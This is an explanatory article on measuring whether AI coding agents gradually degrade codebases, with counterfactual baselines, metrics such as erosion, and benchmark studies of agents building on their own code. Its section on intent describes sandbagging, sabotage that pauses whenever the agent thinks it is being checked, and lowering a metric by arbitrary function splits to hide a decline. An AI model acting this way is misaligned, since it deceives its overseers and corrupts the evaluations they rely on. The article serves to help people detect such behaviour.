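# How to tell whether an AI agent has slowly degraded a codebase or a research programme

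## What slow degradation is and why it needs a comparison

AI agents are language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor and a command line. They now work on a single software project or research programme for months at a time. An agent can leave a project worse than another author would have, even though each piece of its work looked acceptable when the agent submitted it. Cumulative degradation is this kind of loss of quality, built up from many changes that are each small enough to pass as normal work.

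Suppose two authors receive identical copies of a program and the same five features to add. Both add all five. All tests pass on both copies, and a user comparing them would notice no difference. Then a customer asks for a sixth feature. A developer needs one day to add it to the first copy, while an equally good developer needs four days to add it to the second.

Those three extra days come from technical debt, the extra work that a change made today adds to later changes. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992. Martin Fowler's *Technical Debt* (2019) gives a similar example, in which a confusing module structure makes a four-day feature take six days and the two extra days are interest on the debt. Fowler adds that nobody can measure this extra work objectively and that developers' estimates of it are not very accurate, so a real team would not have figures as exact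 as "one day against four".

The usual checks would have missed the problem. A regression test covers behaviour that worked earlier, and developers rerun it to see whether a later change broke that behaviour. Both copies pass all of theirs, because the old features do still work. Static metrics, which are numbers that a tool computes from the text of the code without running it, might differ between the copies. A common one is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with each branch. But some programs have to be complicated, and a high number alone does not tell anyone what the next feature will cost. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, looked for structural properties of agents' changes that went along with failure at the next task, and none of the six they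 tried did. (Only 36 tasks failed in the relevant way, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect.)

Ground truth is the correct answer used to check a measurement or a detector. In the example, it is the pair of numbers, one day and four days, and we have it only because there are two copies. A real project has only one copy, so an owner who sees that a feature took four days can't tell from that alone whether the feature itself was hard or the state of the code made it hard.

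Pan and colleagues built real pairs of this sort by giving an agent the same later task twice, once on top of changes that a project's developers had made and once on top of the agent's own earlier changes. One pair used a Python library that reads crontab entries, which are schedules for recurring jobs. The first task was to make the library run under Python 3, which had dropped a function name that the library used. The developers defined the missing name once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later commits added code that relied on the old name. The agent then had to make the library accept Sunday as the end of a weekday range. It succeeded on the developers' version but failed on its own, where 8 of 10 tests crashed in code unrelated to the request.

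The agent's first change wasn't obviously bad, since it did what the task asked and a reviewer would probably have approved it. The comparison also somewhat favours the developers, because whoever wrote the intervening code could count on the old name working.

### Why a planted bug has an answer key and a slow decline does not

One way to test a code reviewer, human or AI, is to plant bugs in the code and record the file and line of each one. Because each planted bug is either present or absent, the tester can give the reviewer a few hundred planted bugs and a few hundred clean files, then count misses and false alarms against that record.

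In a slow decline, there may be no single change that a reviewer can identify as the fault. Say the second author of the five features copied a forty-line function instead of generalising it, then added a special case to a function that was already long. Both choices are defensible, because copying was less likely to break something and the customer had asked for exactly that special case. A reviewer might dislike them and still be wrong to call them harmful, because how much harm a shortcut does depends on which features come later. As Fowler points out, a terrible area of code is not a problem if nobody has to modify it.

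Projects also get worse under good authors. Parnas argued in *Software Aging* (1994) that software ages even if a team takes every reasonable preventive measure, because designing for change requires predicting which changes will come. One cause he described is that owners can fail to update a product as users' expectations change. He wrote that the first program he built, in 1960, would still do its job perfectly, but nobody would use it. The other cause is that people change a program without understanding its original design idea, so each change adds an exception that the next person has to know about. Understanding the design doesn't fully protect a team either. In *Is High Quality Software Worth the Cost?* (2019), Fowler recalls a technical lead whose project had pleased both the client and the team. The lead thought the architecture wasn't that good, because the team understood only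 at the end how they should have built it.

A record of a project getting worse over time is weak evidence about whoever worked on it. *Inferring Change Effort from Configuration Management Databases* examines a system in which changes became 20% harder to implement each year. Suppose an agent takes over a system with that history and, a year later, changes take 10% more effort than when it started. The project has declined, but if the previous team would have added another 20%, the agent did better than they would have. Conversely, an agent that keeps the effort flat for a year looks harmless, but it may have replaced a team that would have cleaned up the code and made changes easier.

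The harm from slow degradation is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if someone else had done the work, and we can observe only the first. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In medicine, for example, nobody can see the same patient both take a pill and not take it. The problem is slightly easier in software, because anyone can copy a repository and have a second author start from the same point. But the second author would need months to do the work, and the two versions would also diverge for reasons unrelated to quality, because users request new features in response to the ones they got.

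### Degradation as a difference

The idea that decay needs a standard is older than AI agents. In *Does Code Decay?* (2001), Eick, Graves and colleagues studied more than fifteen years of changes to a telephone switching system, covering about 100 million lines of source code and the work of over 10,000 developers. They defined code as decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, judged by the cost of a change, the calendar time it takes and the quality of the software afterwards. By this definition, correct code can be decayed. Software can also gain value as it decays, because the changes that cause the decay add what customers want. The researchers considered adding "than it used to be" to the definition, but noted that the changes people ask for may themselves be getting harder. They conceded that "should be" is central to the definition but elusive.

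Naming a particular author as the standard turns "should" into something one can at least try to estimate. Let the agent and a baseline author start from the same project and face the same requests. Let $T$ be the horizon, the time at which someone takes stock, and let $Q$ be a measure of the project's quality, with higher values better. Degradation is then

$$D(T) = Q_{\text{baseline}}(T) - Q_{\text{agent}}(T).$$

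$D$ is positive if the agent left the project worse than the baseline author would have, and negative if it left the project better. In the opening example, if the first author is the baseline and $Q$ is minus the number of days the sixth feature takes, then $D = (-1) - (-4) = 3$ days.

The first term is the counterfactual baseline, meaning the state the same project would have reached under a different author or process, or the best available estimate of that state. The sixth feature is a downstream task, a later change on top of the code under study that measures how easy the code is to build on. Pan and colleagues use the same difference with the sign reversed (agent minus developers), let $Q$ be whether the agent completes the downstream task, and average over many tasks. Averaging matters because luck affects both terms. An agent given the same five features twice will write two different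 programs, so comparing one program from each of two authors can show a gap even if they are equally good on average.

$Q$ can cover more than ease of change. Pan and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent's past work can hinder its next task. The code may work but be harder to build on, which they call code debt, or it may already fail tests of earlier behaviour when the next task begins. A team that keeps and reruns its regression tests can see these failures directly, so it needs a baseline mostly for code debt, which no test detects. The formula also covers a research programme if $Q$ stands for something like how much the programme has correctly established by time $T$, though that is much harder to measure than days of work.

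### Choices that decide the sign

Two people can accept the formula, look at the same project and disagree about whether $D$ is positive. The table shows an invented project in which the agent spends its first three months cleaning up and then neglects upkeep. The middle columns show how many days a human developer needs to make a typical change.

| Month | Baseline author's version | Agent's version | $D$, in days per change |
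| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.0 | −1.2 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 3.8 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 12 | 4.8 | 5.4 | +0.6 |

**Level or rate.** At month 6, a change takes 0.6 days less on the agent's version than on the baseline author's, so by level the agent has improved the project. But since month 3, the time a change takes has grown by 0.8 days per quarter on the agent's version and 0.2 on the baseline author's, so by rate the agent is degrading the project four times as fast. Someone who takes over the code at month 6 cares mainly about the level. A company deciding whether to leave the agent in charge should care more about the rate. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had real agents extend their own code repeatedly, and tried prompts that asked for cleaner code or for a plan first. The prompts mostly lowered the starting level of two static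 metrics of bad structure, and had little effect on how fast the code then got worse.

Whether a project counts as degraded depends on when it is judged. The same project can count as improved at month 6 and degraded at month 12. A short horizon can also make good work look bad. In Fowler's example, a developer could spend five days clearing up the module structure, which cuts the time for each later feature from six days to four. With the cleanup, one feature takes nine days instead of six, two take thirteen instead of twelve, and three take seventeen instead of eighteen. A test that stopped after two features would therefore rate the developer who did the cleanup below one who skipped it. Sloppy work is faster at first and slower later. Fowler says careful work overtakes it within weeks, not months, but he bases this on asking skilled developers he knows, because he sees no way to measure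 what a software team delivers.

**Who does the later work.** The days in the table are a human developer's. Suppose that at month 12 an AI agent would need 50 minutes for the typical change on the agent's version and 60 on the baseline author's, perhaps because the agent writes long, repetitive code that tires people but doesn't slow a model down. The project would then be degraded for humans but improved for AI agents. ISO 25010, as worded on the reference site arc42, defines maintainability by how well "the intended maintainers" can modify a product, so an assessment has to state who they are. Eick and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with human developers, because the difficulty of a change depends on who makes it and they had no definitive way to adjust for ability. Pan and colleagues found that when an agent's earlier code passed all earlier tests, the same agent did about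 as well building on it as building on the developers' code. We can infer little from this about how well a person would work with the agent's code.

**Whether speed may offset quality.** Suppose the agent's way of working saved 45 days of labour during the year, but from month 12 each change takes 0.6 days longer than it otherwise would have. If that gap holds, the owner is 15 days ahead after 50 further changes, breaks even after 75, and is 15 days behind after 100. It seems right to count the speed for a prototype the team will throw away next month. Doing so is riskier for a suspected agent, since a fast one could do a good deal of damage before the total turned negative. Reporting speed and quality separately lets the project's owner decide how to weigh them.

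An evaluator has to make these choices before seeing the numbers, because anyone who makes them afterwards can reach either answer from this one project.

### Worse, caused and intended

AI companies now use agents to write most of their code and do much of their research, so a slow decline in that work could spread into the systems they use to build and test their next models. To decide whether to change how they assign work, replace the agent or treat it as hostile, they need to answer three separate questions: is the work worse than the baseline, did the agent make it worse, and did it do so on purpose?

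An estimate of $D$ shows whether the work is worse. It would also identify the cause if the baseline differed from the real history only in its author, but this is rarely the case. Suppose a company finds that the modules its agent maintains are in worse shape than those its staff maintain. The staff may have given the agent the modules that nobody wanted. Eick and colleagues list other causes of decay that have little to do with the programmer's skill, including vague requirements, time pressure and staff turnover. The same doubt applies to a study of 39 proprietary codebases that Fowler cites, in which developers took more than twice as long to resolve issues in low-quality code. Bad code probably does slow people down, but a hard problem can produce both tangled code and slow fixes. The bias can also favour the agent. If it got the easy modules, $D$ could be zero even though the agent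 had done real damage.

Intent is even harder to establish. The second author in the opening example could have been a novice, been in a hurry, or wanted the company to fail, and the sixth feature would take four days in each case. Ordinary agents degrade code as they extend it, so a positive $D$ against human developers is roughly what we should expect from an agent with no bad intentions.

A negative $D$ doesn't rule out sandbagging either, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. Detecting it requires a baseline that reflects what this agent could have done. Suppose that after a year a typical change takes 4.8 days on the human team's version and 4.5 on the agent's, but would have taken 3.5 if the agent had worked honestly. $D$ is then −0.3 days against the human team, an improvement, but +1.0 against the agent's own honest work. Even the second figure doesn't prove intent,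 since the agent may have been unlucky or may have read its instructions as a request for speed. To establish sabotage, developers would need other evidence, such as the agent's written reasoning or a decline that stops whenever the agent believes someone is checking. An agent can also try to cause harm and fail, in which case $D$ is about zero and comparing codebases won't reveal the attempt.

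## Measuring the structure of code as it grows

Estimating $D$ requires a value of $Q$ for each version of a project, and static metrics are the easiest way to get one. A tool can compute them for every commit in a project's history without anyone building on the code. But a metric only counts some feature of the text that tends to accompany hard-to-change code, and an author can often alter that feature without making the code any easier to change.

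### What the common metrics count

The simplest measure is the number of lines of code, usually excluding blank lines and comments. More code takes longer to read, so the line count is a reasonable first guess at how much work a change will take. But projects also grow because users want more from them, and a program that doubled in length over a year may simply do twice as much.

Cyclomatic complexity gives each function 1 point plus 1 for every branch, such as an `if`, a loop or an `and` inside a condition. Nesting doesn't affect the score, so three `if` statements in a row and three inside one another both score 4. SonarSource devised cognitive complexity partly to fix this. In that metric, a branch adds more points the more deeply it is nested, so the three in a row score 3 and the three nested ones score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Both metrics score one function at a time, and neither changes if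 a developer makes two modules depend on each other's internals.

Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity can move in opposite directions. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, Sagenschneider (2026) had an AI agent add sixty business rules to a small web application, ten times for each combination of instructions and software framework. When the instructions asked for well-structured code, total cyclomatic complexity ended about 4–6% higher than with no such request, while total cognitive complexity ended about 9% lower. This is probably because the agent wrote more, smaller functions. Each new function adds a point to the cyclomatic total, but moving code into it reduces nesting, which lowers the cognitive total. Whether the request seems to have made the code more or less complex therefore depends on which metric is used.

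The Maintainability Index, from the early 1990s, combines several counts into one score. In its best-known form,

$$MI = 171 - 5.2\ln V - 0.23\,G - 16.2\ln L,$$

where $L$ is lines of code, $G$ is cyclomatic complexity and $V$ is Halstead volume, a measure of how many symbols the code contains and how many of them are different. A higher score is supposed to mean code that is easier to maintain. In practice the index mostly reflects size. If a function doubles in length and its volume doubles too, it loses $(5.2 + 16.2)\ln 2 \approx 14.8$ points. If its complexity doubles from 10 to 20 and nothing else changes, it loses 2.3. Tools often average the index over files, so an author can also raise a project's score by adding short files and leaving the bad ones alone.

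Duplication is the share of lines that a clone detector matches to other lines in the project. Copying does harm when every copy needs the same change and the developer misses one, but many copies never need to change together. *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* (Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues) lists an earlier study of two Java projects in which only 36% of the duplicated code needed consistent changes. Clone detectors also tend to miss functions that do the same job in different ways. An agent could easily write a second such function if it didn't know the first existed.

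Rule checkers search code for a list of named patterns, which range from trivial to serious. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026), an agent fixing the violations one checker reported removed repeated strings and commented-out code, but it also broke up switch statements of more than 200 lines and moved functions out of a 2,800-line class. The number of violations could fall a long way through the trivial fixes alone. No list of patterns covers whether the modules divide the problem sensibly.

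CodeHealth, a commercial score from CodeScene, grades each file from 1 to 10 on about 25 properties, including deep nesting, overlong functions and duplication. In the study of 39 codebases that Fowler cites, fixes took longer in code with low scores. That is better evidence than most metrics have, although CodeScene's founder co-wrote the study. CodeScene keeps the exact weights private, so outsiders can't work out which property moved a score.

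### How SlopCodeBench measures decline

SlopCodeBench, a benchmark from Orlanski and colleagues, requires agents to build on their own earlier decisions, whereas most coding benchmarks give an agent a single task in code that people wrote. It contains 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from a specification. At each later one, it receives an extension to the specification and has to extend the code it already wrote. The agent starts each checkpoint in a fresh session, so it can learn about its earlier reasoning only from the files.

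The specification describes only external behaviour, such as command-line options and output format, which hidden tests check. The agent chooses the internal structure. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for exact text or regular expressions. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and the third adds code patterns with placeholders. An agent that separated the kinds of search from the start would find the third checkpoint easy. In one solution, the agent instead kept adding cases to a single function, which had reached 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint.

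The benchmark's measure of structure starts by giving each function $f$ a mass:

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}.$$

CC is cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is source lines of code. Structural erosion is then the share of the codebase's mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\ \text{CC}(f) > 10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{mass}(f)}.$$

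Suppose a program has three small functions, each 16 lines long with a complexity of 4, and one large function that is 36 lines long with a complexity of 12. The agent has to add a feature and can put it in the large function or in a new helper.

| Version | Mass of large function | Mass of small functions | Erosion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the feature | 12 × √36 = 72 | 3 × 16 = 48 | 72/120 = 0.60 |
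| Feature in the large function (now complexity 15, 49 lines) | 15 × √49 = 105 | 48 | 105/153 = 0.69 |
| Feature in a new helper (complexity 4, 16 lines) | 72 | 4 × 16 = 64 | 72/136 = 0.53 |

The helper scores better on this metric, and it is usually the better choice. However, the large function is just as hard to work on in the last row as in the first. Erosion fell only because there is more simple code around that function. Ten such helpers would lower erosion to 72/280 = 0.26, whether or not the program needed them.

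A second metric, verbosity, is there to catch unnecessary code:

$$\text{verbosity} = \frac{|\text{flagged lines} \cup \text{cloned lines}|}{\text{lines of code}}.$$

A line counts as flagged if it matches one of a few hundred patterns of wasteful Python, such as nested `if` statements that the author could have combined. If a 200-line program has 50 flagged lines and 30 cloned lines, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is (50 + 30 − 10)/200 = 0.35.

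### Agents and human repositories

When Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 agents, the number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7 in the average program, and the highest complexity of any function rose from 27.5 to 69. Verbosity grew mostly through copying, since structural duplication rose by 96% while the density of flagged patterns rose by only 0.3%.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 built a command-line tool for managing resources. Its main function started at 38 lines and used a standard library to read the command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the agent had replaced the library with a handwritten loop, with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options. The function had grown to 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92, making its mass roughly 18 times as large. The task didn't require this, and a single shared helper would have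 avoided most of it.

To find out what is normal in code written by people, Orlanski and colleagues computed the same metrics on 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion growth per checkpoint | 0.0264 | 0.0053 (median) |
| Verbosity growth per checkpoint | 0.0144 | 0.0022 (median) |
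| Share with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |
| Share with rising verbosity | 75.5% | 68% |

(For people, a checkpoint is a sampled commit. The 53% is 103 of 196 repositories, because that comparison left out the rest of the panel.)

Verbosity rises almost as often in human projects as in agents' programs, so a rising score alone is weak evidence of who wrote the code. The two differ in how fast it rises. There is reason to doubt that erosion tracks quality closely, because projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity, average 0.33, while those with more than 10,000 average 0.37. Flask and scikit-learn, both widely used libraries, score 0.21 and 0.41. Verbosity is an imperfect measure too. The machine-learning library transformers has a verbosity score of 0.45, about the same as the average agent, largely because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of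 models.

Another caveat is that much of the agents' code was wrong as well as badly structured. No agent solved a whole problem, and the best one passed 14.8% of checkpoints under the strict criterion, which also requires passing the tests from all earlier checkpoints. Cumulative degradation is mainly a worry when the work looks acceptable, but most of these programs would have failed a thorough test suite.

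Prompts that asked for better code made the code start out much better but didn't slow its decline. One prompt warned against overlong functions, heavy nesting, trivial wrappers and single-use variables. It lowered average erosion from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4, from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT-5.3 Codex. The metrics count many of the same patterns, so some of the drop may come from agents avoiding those patterns rather than from better design. Only GPT-5.4's code improved from start to end under this prompt. Strict pass rates fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

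### Newer models

Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, has a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench* with scores for models released since. The leaderboard reports average levels, not growth per checkpoint. The rows below include the older GPT-5.5 for comparison, and effort is how much reasoning the model is set to do.

| Model | Effort | Strict pass rate | Erosion | Verbosity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
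| GPT-5.5 | high | 14.8% | 0.494 | 0.319 |
| GPT-6 Sol | extra high | 13.3% | 0.754 | 0.363 |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 14.8% | 0.701 | 0.229 |
| GPT-6 Astra | extra high | 16.3% | 0.559 | 0.158 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 14.3% | 0.700 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | extra high | 12.8% | 0.495 | 0.240 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | extra high | 13.3% | 0.467 | 0.240 |

Verbosity has fallen a lot, and GPT-6 Astra at its higher setting is below the human average of 0.19. Erosion hasn't clearly improved. Every GPT-6 run on the leaderboard has a worse erosion score than GPT-5.5, and all of these models are well above the human average of 0.34.

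The effort setting matters about as much as the model. Opus 5.5's erosion differs by 0.205 between its two settings, as much as an average agent in the original study added over eight checkpoints. A company that lowered the setting to save money could therefore see what looks like a long decline in its agent's work, and would need to rule out the setting change before suspecting anything worse.

Scores also depend on the version of the measuring tool. An earlier copy of Snorkel AI's leaderboard gives GPT-5.5 a verbosity score of 0.269 and GPT-5.3 Codex 0.336. What appear to be the same runs now score 0.319 and 0.461, while their erosion scores are unchanged. Snorkel AI gives no reason, but flagging more patterns or using a more sensitive clone detector would raise verbosity scores. Anyone tracking a project over months should recompute the old scores whenever the tool changes.

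### Lowering the score without helping the next developer

The large function in the worked example has a complexity of 12, which means 11 branches. Suppose an agent splits it into two 18-line functions, one with 6 branches and the other with 5. Their complexities are 7 and 6. Neither is above 10, so erosion drops from 0.60 to 0, even though the code still has all 11 branches.

The split may or may not improve the code, and erosion is 0 in both cases. If the function is split at a natural boundary, a developer can now change one half without reading the other. But a split in the middle of a calculation, where the first half has to pass a dozen variables to the second, probably makes the code harder to follow than it was.

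The threshold also means that a small edit can change the metric sharply in a small program. If the large function had a complexity of exactly 10, erosion would be 0. Adding one `and` to an existing condition would raise the complexity to 11 and erosion to 66/114 = 0.58.

Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, tested how agents respond when they receive this kind of measurement as they work. After each turn that changed code, the agent got general advice on refactoring plus a list of the functions it had just changed whose complexity was above 6. Agents in a control group got only the advice. On 35 SlopCodeBench problems, the control runs ended with an average erosion of 0.43 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 0.53 for GLM-5.3 Flash and 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna. With the list, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. A fourth model, Claude Haiku 5.5, averaged only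 0.046 with the advice alone. So agents need not produce the steady rise in erosion that Orlanski and colleagues found, at least by this measure.

Chapados and colleagues then checked how much of this came from splitting functions. They recomputed erosion for both these runs and the control runs as if every function with only one caller were written inside that caller. For DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, only 8–18% of the difference remained, a range that includes runs that also got a report on untested lines. The total number of branches fell by 14–21%, so the agents simplified some of the logic as well as moving it around.

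I would not conclude from this that most of the improvement was fake.

The check undoes good splits along with bad ones. The researchers read 20 of the largest reductions and judged that 17 had divided the code into named, testable concepts. But the list had no detectable effect on how many hidden tests the final programs passed, and the experiment did not measure whether the code was easier to build on. An agent that cut its functions at arbitrary points would get the same near-zero score, and an agent trying to hide a decline could easily do this.

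Erosion also doesn't measure where the complex functions are. Sagenschneider compared two frameworks and is affiliated with the second. In the first, each new business rule went into a shared request handler. In the second, each rule became a separate function. When the agents weren't asked for quality, average erosion was worse in the second framework, at 0.126 against 0.087, though the gap was within the noise even with ten runs on each side. Yet in the first framework, 62% of the mass above the threshold was in the one class that agents had to edit for every new rule, while in the second, the equivalent class had none. Much of the complexity in both came from self-contained algorithms, such as a checksum, which a developer can usually leave alone. The agents' costs and working times were lower with the more concentrated code, so it isn't obvious that spreading complexity out is better.

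### Small new programs against mature repositories

SlopCodeBench programs start from nothing, while some repositories in the human panel have up to two million lines. Because erosion is a share, the same piece of bad code raises it much more in a small program. Adding a function with a complexity of 15 and 49 lines (mass 105) to a codebase with an erosion of 0.34 raises erosion by 0.17 if the codebase's total mass is 300, but by only 0.002 if it is 30,000. An agent could therefore write code exactly as a human team does and still have its erosion grow much faster per checkpoint.

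Another experiment by Chapados and colleagues suggests that this effect is large. They had the same four models carry out 35 updates across six published Python projects, each taking a project to its next release. The projects began with an average erosion of 0.33, almost the same as the human panel. In the control runs, erosion changed by an average of less than 0.001 per update for every model, compared with 0.0264 per checkpoint in SlopCodeBench. The agents only partly completed the updates, which explains some of the difference, but probably not a factor of about thirty.

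The comparison also uses different units of time, which could bias it in the other direction. An agent's checkpoint is one extension to a specification, while thirty commits sampled from a project's whole history may be months apart, with a lot of work between each pair. The fivefold gap in growth rates could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between agents and people working on the same project.

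### Do these features slow human maintainers down?

Long before coding agents, developers called features like these code smells, meaning patterns that experienced programmers take as signs of bad design. Examples include a God Method (a function that does far too much) and Feature Envy (a function that mostly uses another class's data). Sjøberg and colleagues tested whether code with smells takes longer to maintain. Four companies had each built a Java web application from the same requirements. The researchers hired six professional developers, who each carried out three maintenance tasks on one of the systems and then repeated them on a second, while a plug-in recorded the time they spent on each file.

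Files with at least one smell were on average twice as long as files with none. Once the researchers adjusted for file size and number of changes, none of the 12 smells they examined was significantly associated with more effort, and one was associated with less. These two factors accounted for almost all of the variation that their model explained.

Soh, Yamashita and colleagues (2016), in *Do Code Smells Impact the Effort of Different Maintenance Programming Activities?*, broke down the time in the same recordings by activity. Smells mattered more than file size for editing and navigating, while file size mattered more for reading and searching. The size of the change mattered more than either. Smells may therefore slow down only some kinds of work, but because the data come from the same six developers, this study refines the first result without independently testing it.

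Other studies have mixed results. In an experiment that Sjøberg and colleagues cite, 24 students and professionals answered questions about unfamiliar code. A God Class or a God Method alone made no difference, but the two together increased effort and reduced correct answers. *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a review of 38 studies, found that smells still had an inconsistent effect on directly measured effort after accounting for size and the amount of change. The link between smells and faults was more consistent, especially for smells in the design of classes and modules. Erosion counts overgrown functions, so it covers only smells with a weaker link to faults.

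Line count therefore has a better record than most of the metrics meant to improve on it. Orlanski and colleagues also found that it predicted the cost of an agent's next checkpoint better than erosion did. But the Sjøberg study's adjustments may have hidden part of the harm it was looking for. If smelly code forces developers to revise a file more often, adjusting for the number of changes removes that part of the harm. Adjusting for file size does the same if a bad habit, such as copying, makes files longer.

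Adjusting for size would usually be a mistake when estimating $D$. Soh and colleagues report that the four systems ranged from about 10,800 to 29,900 lines in total, for the same requirements. When two authors have implemented the same requests, a difference in length comes from how they chose to write the code, and it is one way either may have left the project worse.

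## Measuring how hard the next change becomes

Static metrics are useful only as guesses about how much work the next change will take. Evaluators can measure that work directly by giving the same worker the same later task on two versions of a codebase and seeing which version the worker does better on. This doesn't require agreement on what good code looks like, but researchers have to create the second version.

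### How a paired test works

To compare an agent's code with that of a project's developers, an evaluator would:

1. choose an earlier task and a later task in the same project, with tests for both that the agent never sees;
2. obtain two versions of the project with the earlier task done, one by the developers and one by the agent, and keep everything else identical;
3. run the tests of earlier behaviour on both versions and record any failures;
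4. give the later task to the same worker on each version, with the same instructions, tools and limits;
5. run the same hidden tests on both results, and repeat the procedure for many tasks.

Only the author of the earlier code differs between the two runs, so a gap that persists over many tasks should come from that code. If $h$ of $N$ later tasks succeed only on the developers' version and $a$ succeed only on the agent's, the difference in success rate is

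$$\Delta = \frac{a-h}{N}.$$

Say a worker attempts 100 later tasks and solves 12 of them only on the developers' version and 7 only on the agent's. Then $\Delta$ is −5 points. The other 81 tasks end the same way on both versions, so they don't affect the difference. Some of the 19 disagreements are probably due to luck, because a worker that attempts the same task twice on the same code will sometimes succeed only once.

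The size of the gap also depends on the worker. If the later tasks are so easy that the worker solves all of them on both versions, or so hard that it solves none, $\Delta$ is zero however bad the code is. A gap that appears with a weak model may therefore disappear with a stronger one on the same code.

AI agents are convenient for repeating the same task on different versions, because each run can start in a fresh session with no memory of the others. A person who has already done the task on one version will find it easier on the next, so studies with people tend to use different people for each version, and differences in their ability add noise.

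### Agents building on functions they rewrote

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) created such pairs with a method called CodeThread. They started from 1,377 tasks in four existing coding benchmarks. Each task includes a real project, a description of a bug or missing feature, the developers' solution and tests.

CodeThread turns each of these into two tasks. It first deletes the bodies of the functions the original task concerns, leaving their names and parameters, and a language model describes what the missing code should do. The agent then fills in the functions from this description. Its version must pass every test of existing behaviour and fail every test for the original task, which confirms that the agent has restored the old functions without already doing the later work. The same agent then attempts the original task twice, once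 on the project's own code and once on the version containing the functions the agent wrote.

Four models attempted the tasks. The number that survived the filter differed between them, so the fairest comparison uses the 406 tasks that all four had in common. Adding up the published results for those tasks gives:

| Model | Solved on human-written code | Solved on agent-written code | Difference, in points |
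| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 | 191 | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | −6.2 |

The average drop was about 5.5 points. The largest drop for a single model and benchmark was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, where solutions often span several files. Average drops were smaller for bug fixes (4.1 points) than for refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it does (8.2 points). GPT-5 had no overall disadvantage, so agent-written code does not always have this effect.

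Across all the runs, the agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other in 454 cases. In 64.3% of these, it succeeded on the human-written code. Patel and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to see what distinguished those cases from the other 35.7%. Four static metrics of the first step, including cyclomatic complexity and lines of code, showed almost no effect, though their intervals were wide enough that a moderate effect is still possible.

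A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors. Suppose a function looks up a customer's time zone. If there isn't one, the developers' version raises an error, while the agent's returns an empty value. Tests that always supply a time zone pass on both versions. If a later task is to warn customers whose time zone is missing, the worker can catch the error on the developers' version, but the agent's version raises none.

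When the agent's first step contained a difference of this kind, the odds that only the human-written version succeeded were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). If the probability were otherwise 50%, it would be about 65% instead. A language model assigned the labels, and a person who checked 50 of them found 48 on the correct side of this distinction.

Error handling still explains only part of the gap. In 262 cases, only the human-written version succeeded and the agent's functions differed from it in more than style. The language model traced the failing test to that difference in 54 of them. This count may understate how much the differences matter, since many of the other failures are probably luck. Larger second patches on the agent's version were also associated with failure, but their size could be a symptom, because a struggling agent may write more code.

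The method may be somewhat unfair to the agents, because the descriptions can introduce differences that the researchers later count. One published description, for a function in the astronomy library astropy, includes an instruction to raise an error if the inputs have incompatible shapes, but none of the four implementation steps it lists includes this check. An agent that followed the instruction would probably write stricter code than the developers did.

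The other problem is that the filter removes some of the agents' best work from the comparison. In a bug-fixing task, the developers' starting code contains the bug. If the agent writes the function correctly the first time, its version passes some of the tests for the later task, and CodeThread discards the case. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of Python bug fixes, only 186 to 233 of 441 tasks remained, depending on the model. Many of the others may have been dropped because the agent failed to restore the old behaviour, and Patel and colleagues say that early fixes were often incidental.

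### Agents building on their own earlier changes

In SWE-Maintain, a benchmark built by Pan and colleagues, the agent does whole tasks from short instructions and then has to build on its own earlier code. The benchmark has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects, each a sequence of three real changes from the project's history. The researchers replayed the developers' patches in order and kept an episode only if each patch also passed the tests for the earlier changes, apart from a few tests that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails on the agent's version, the agent's code is at fault.

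Five coding systems, each with two models, attempted the second and third changes from both starting points, for 1,996 pairs in total. An attempt counts as a success below only if the new task works and all earlier tests pass. The last column excludes the earlier tests.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Success on developers' version | Success on agent's version | Difference, in points | Difference on the new task alone |
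| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |

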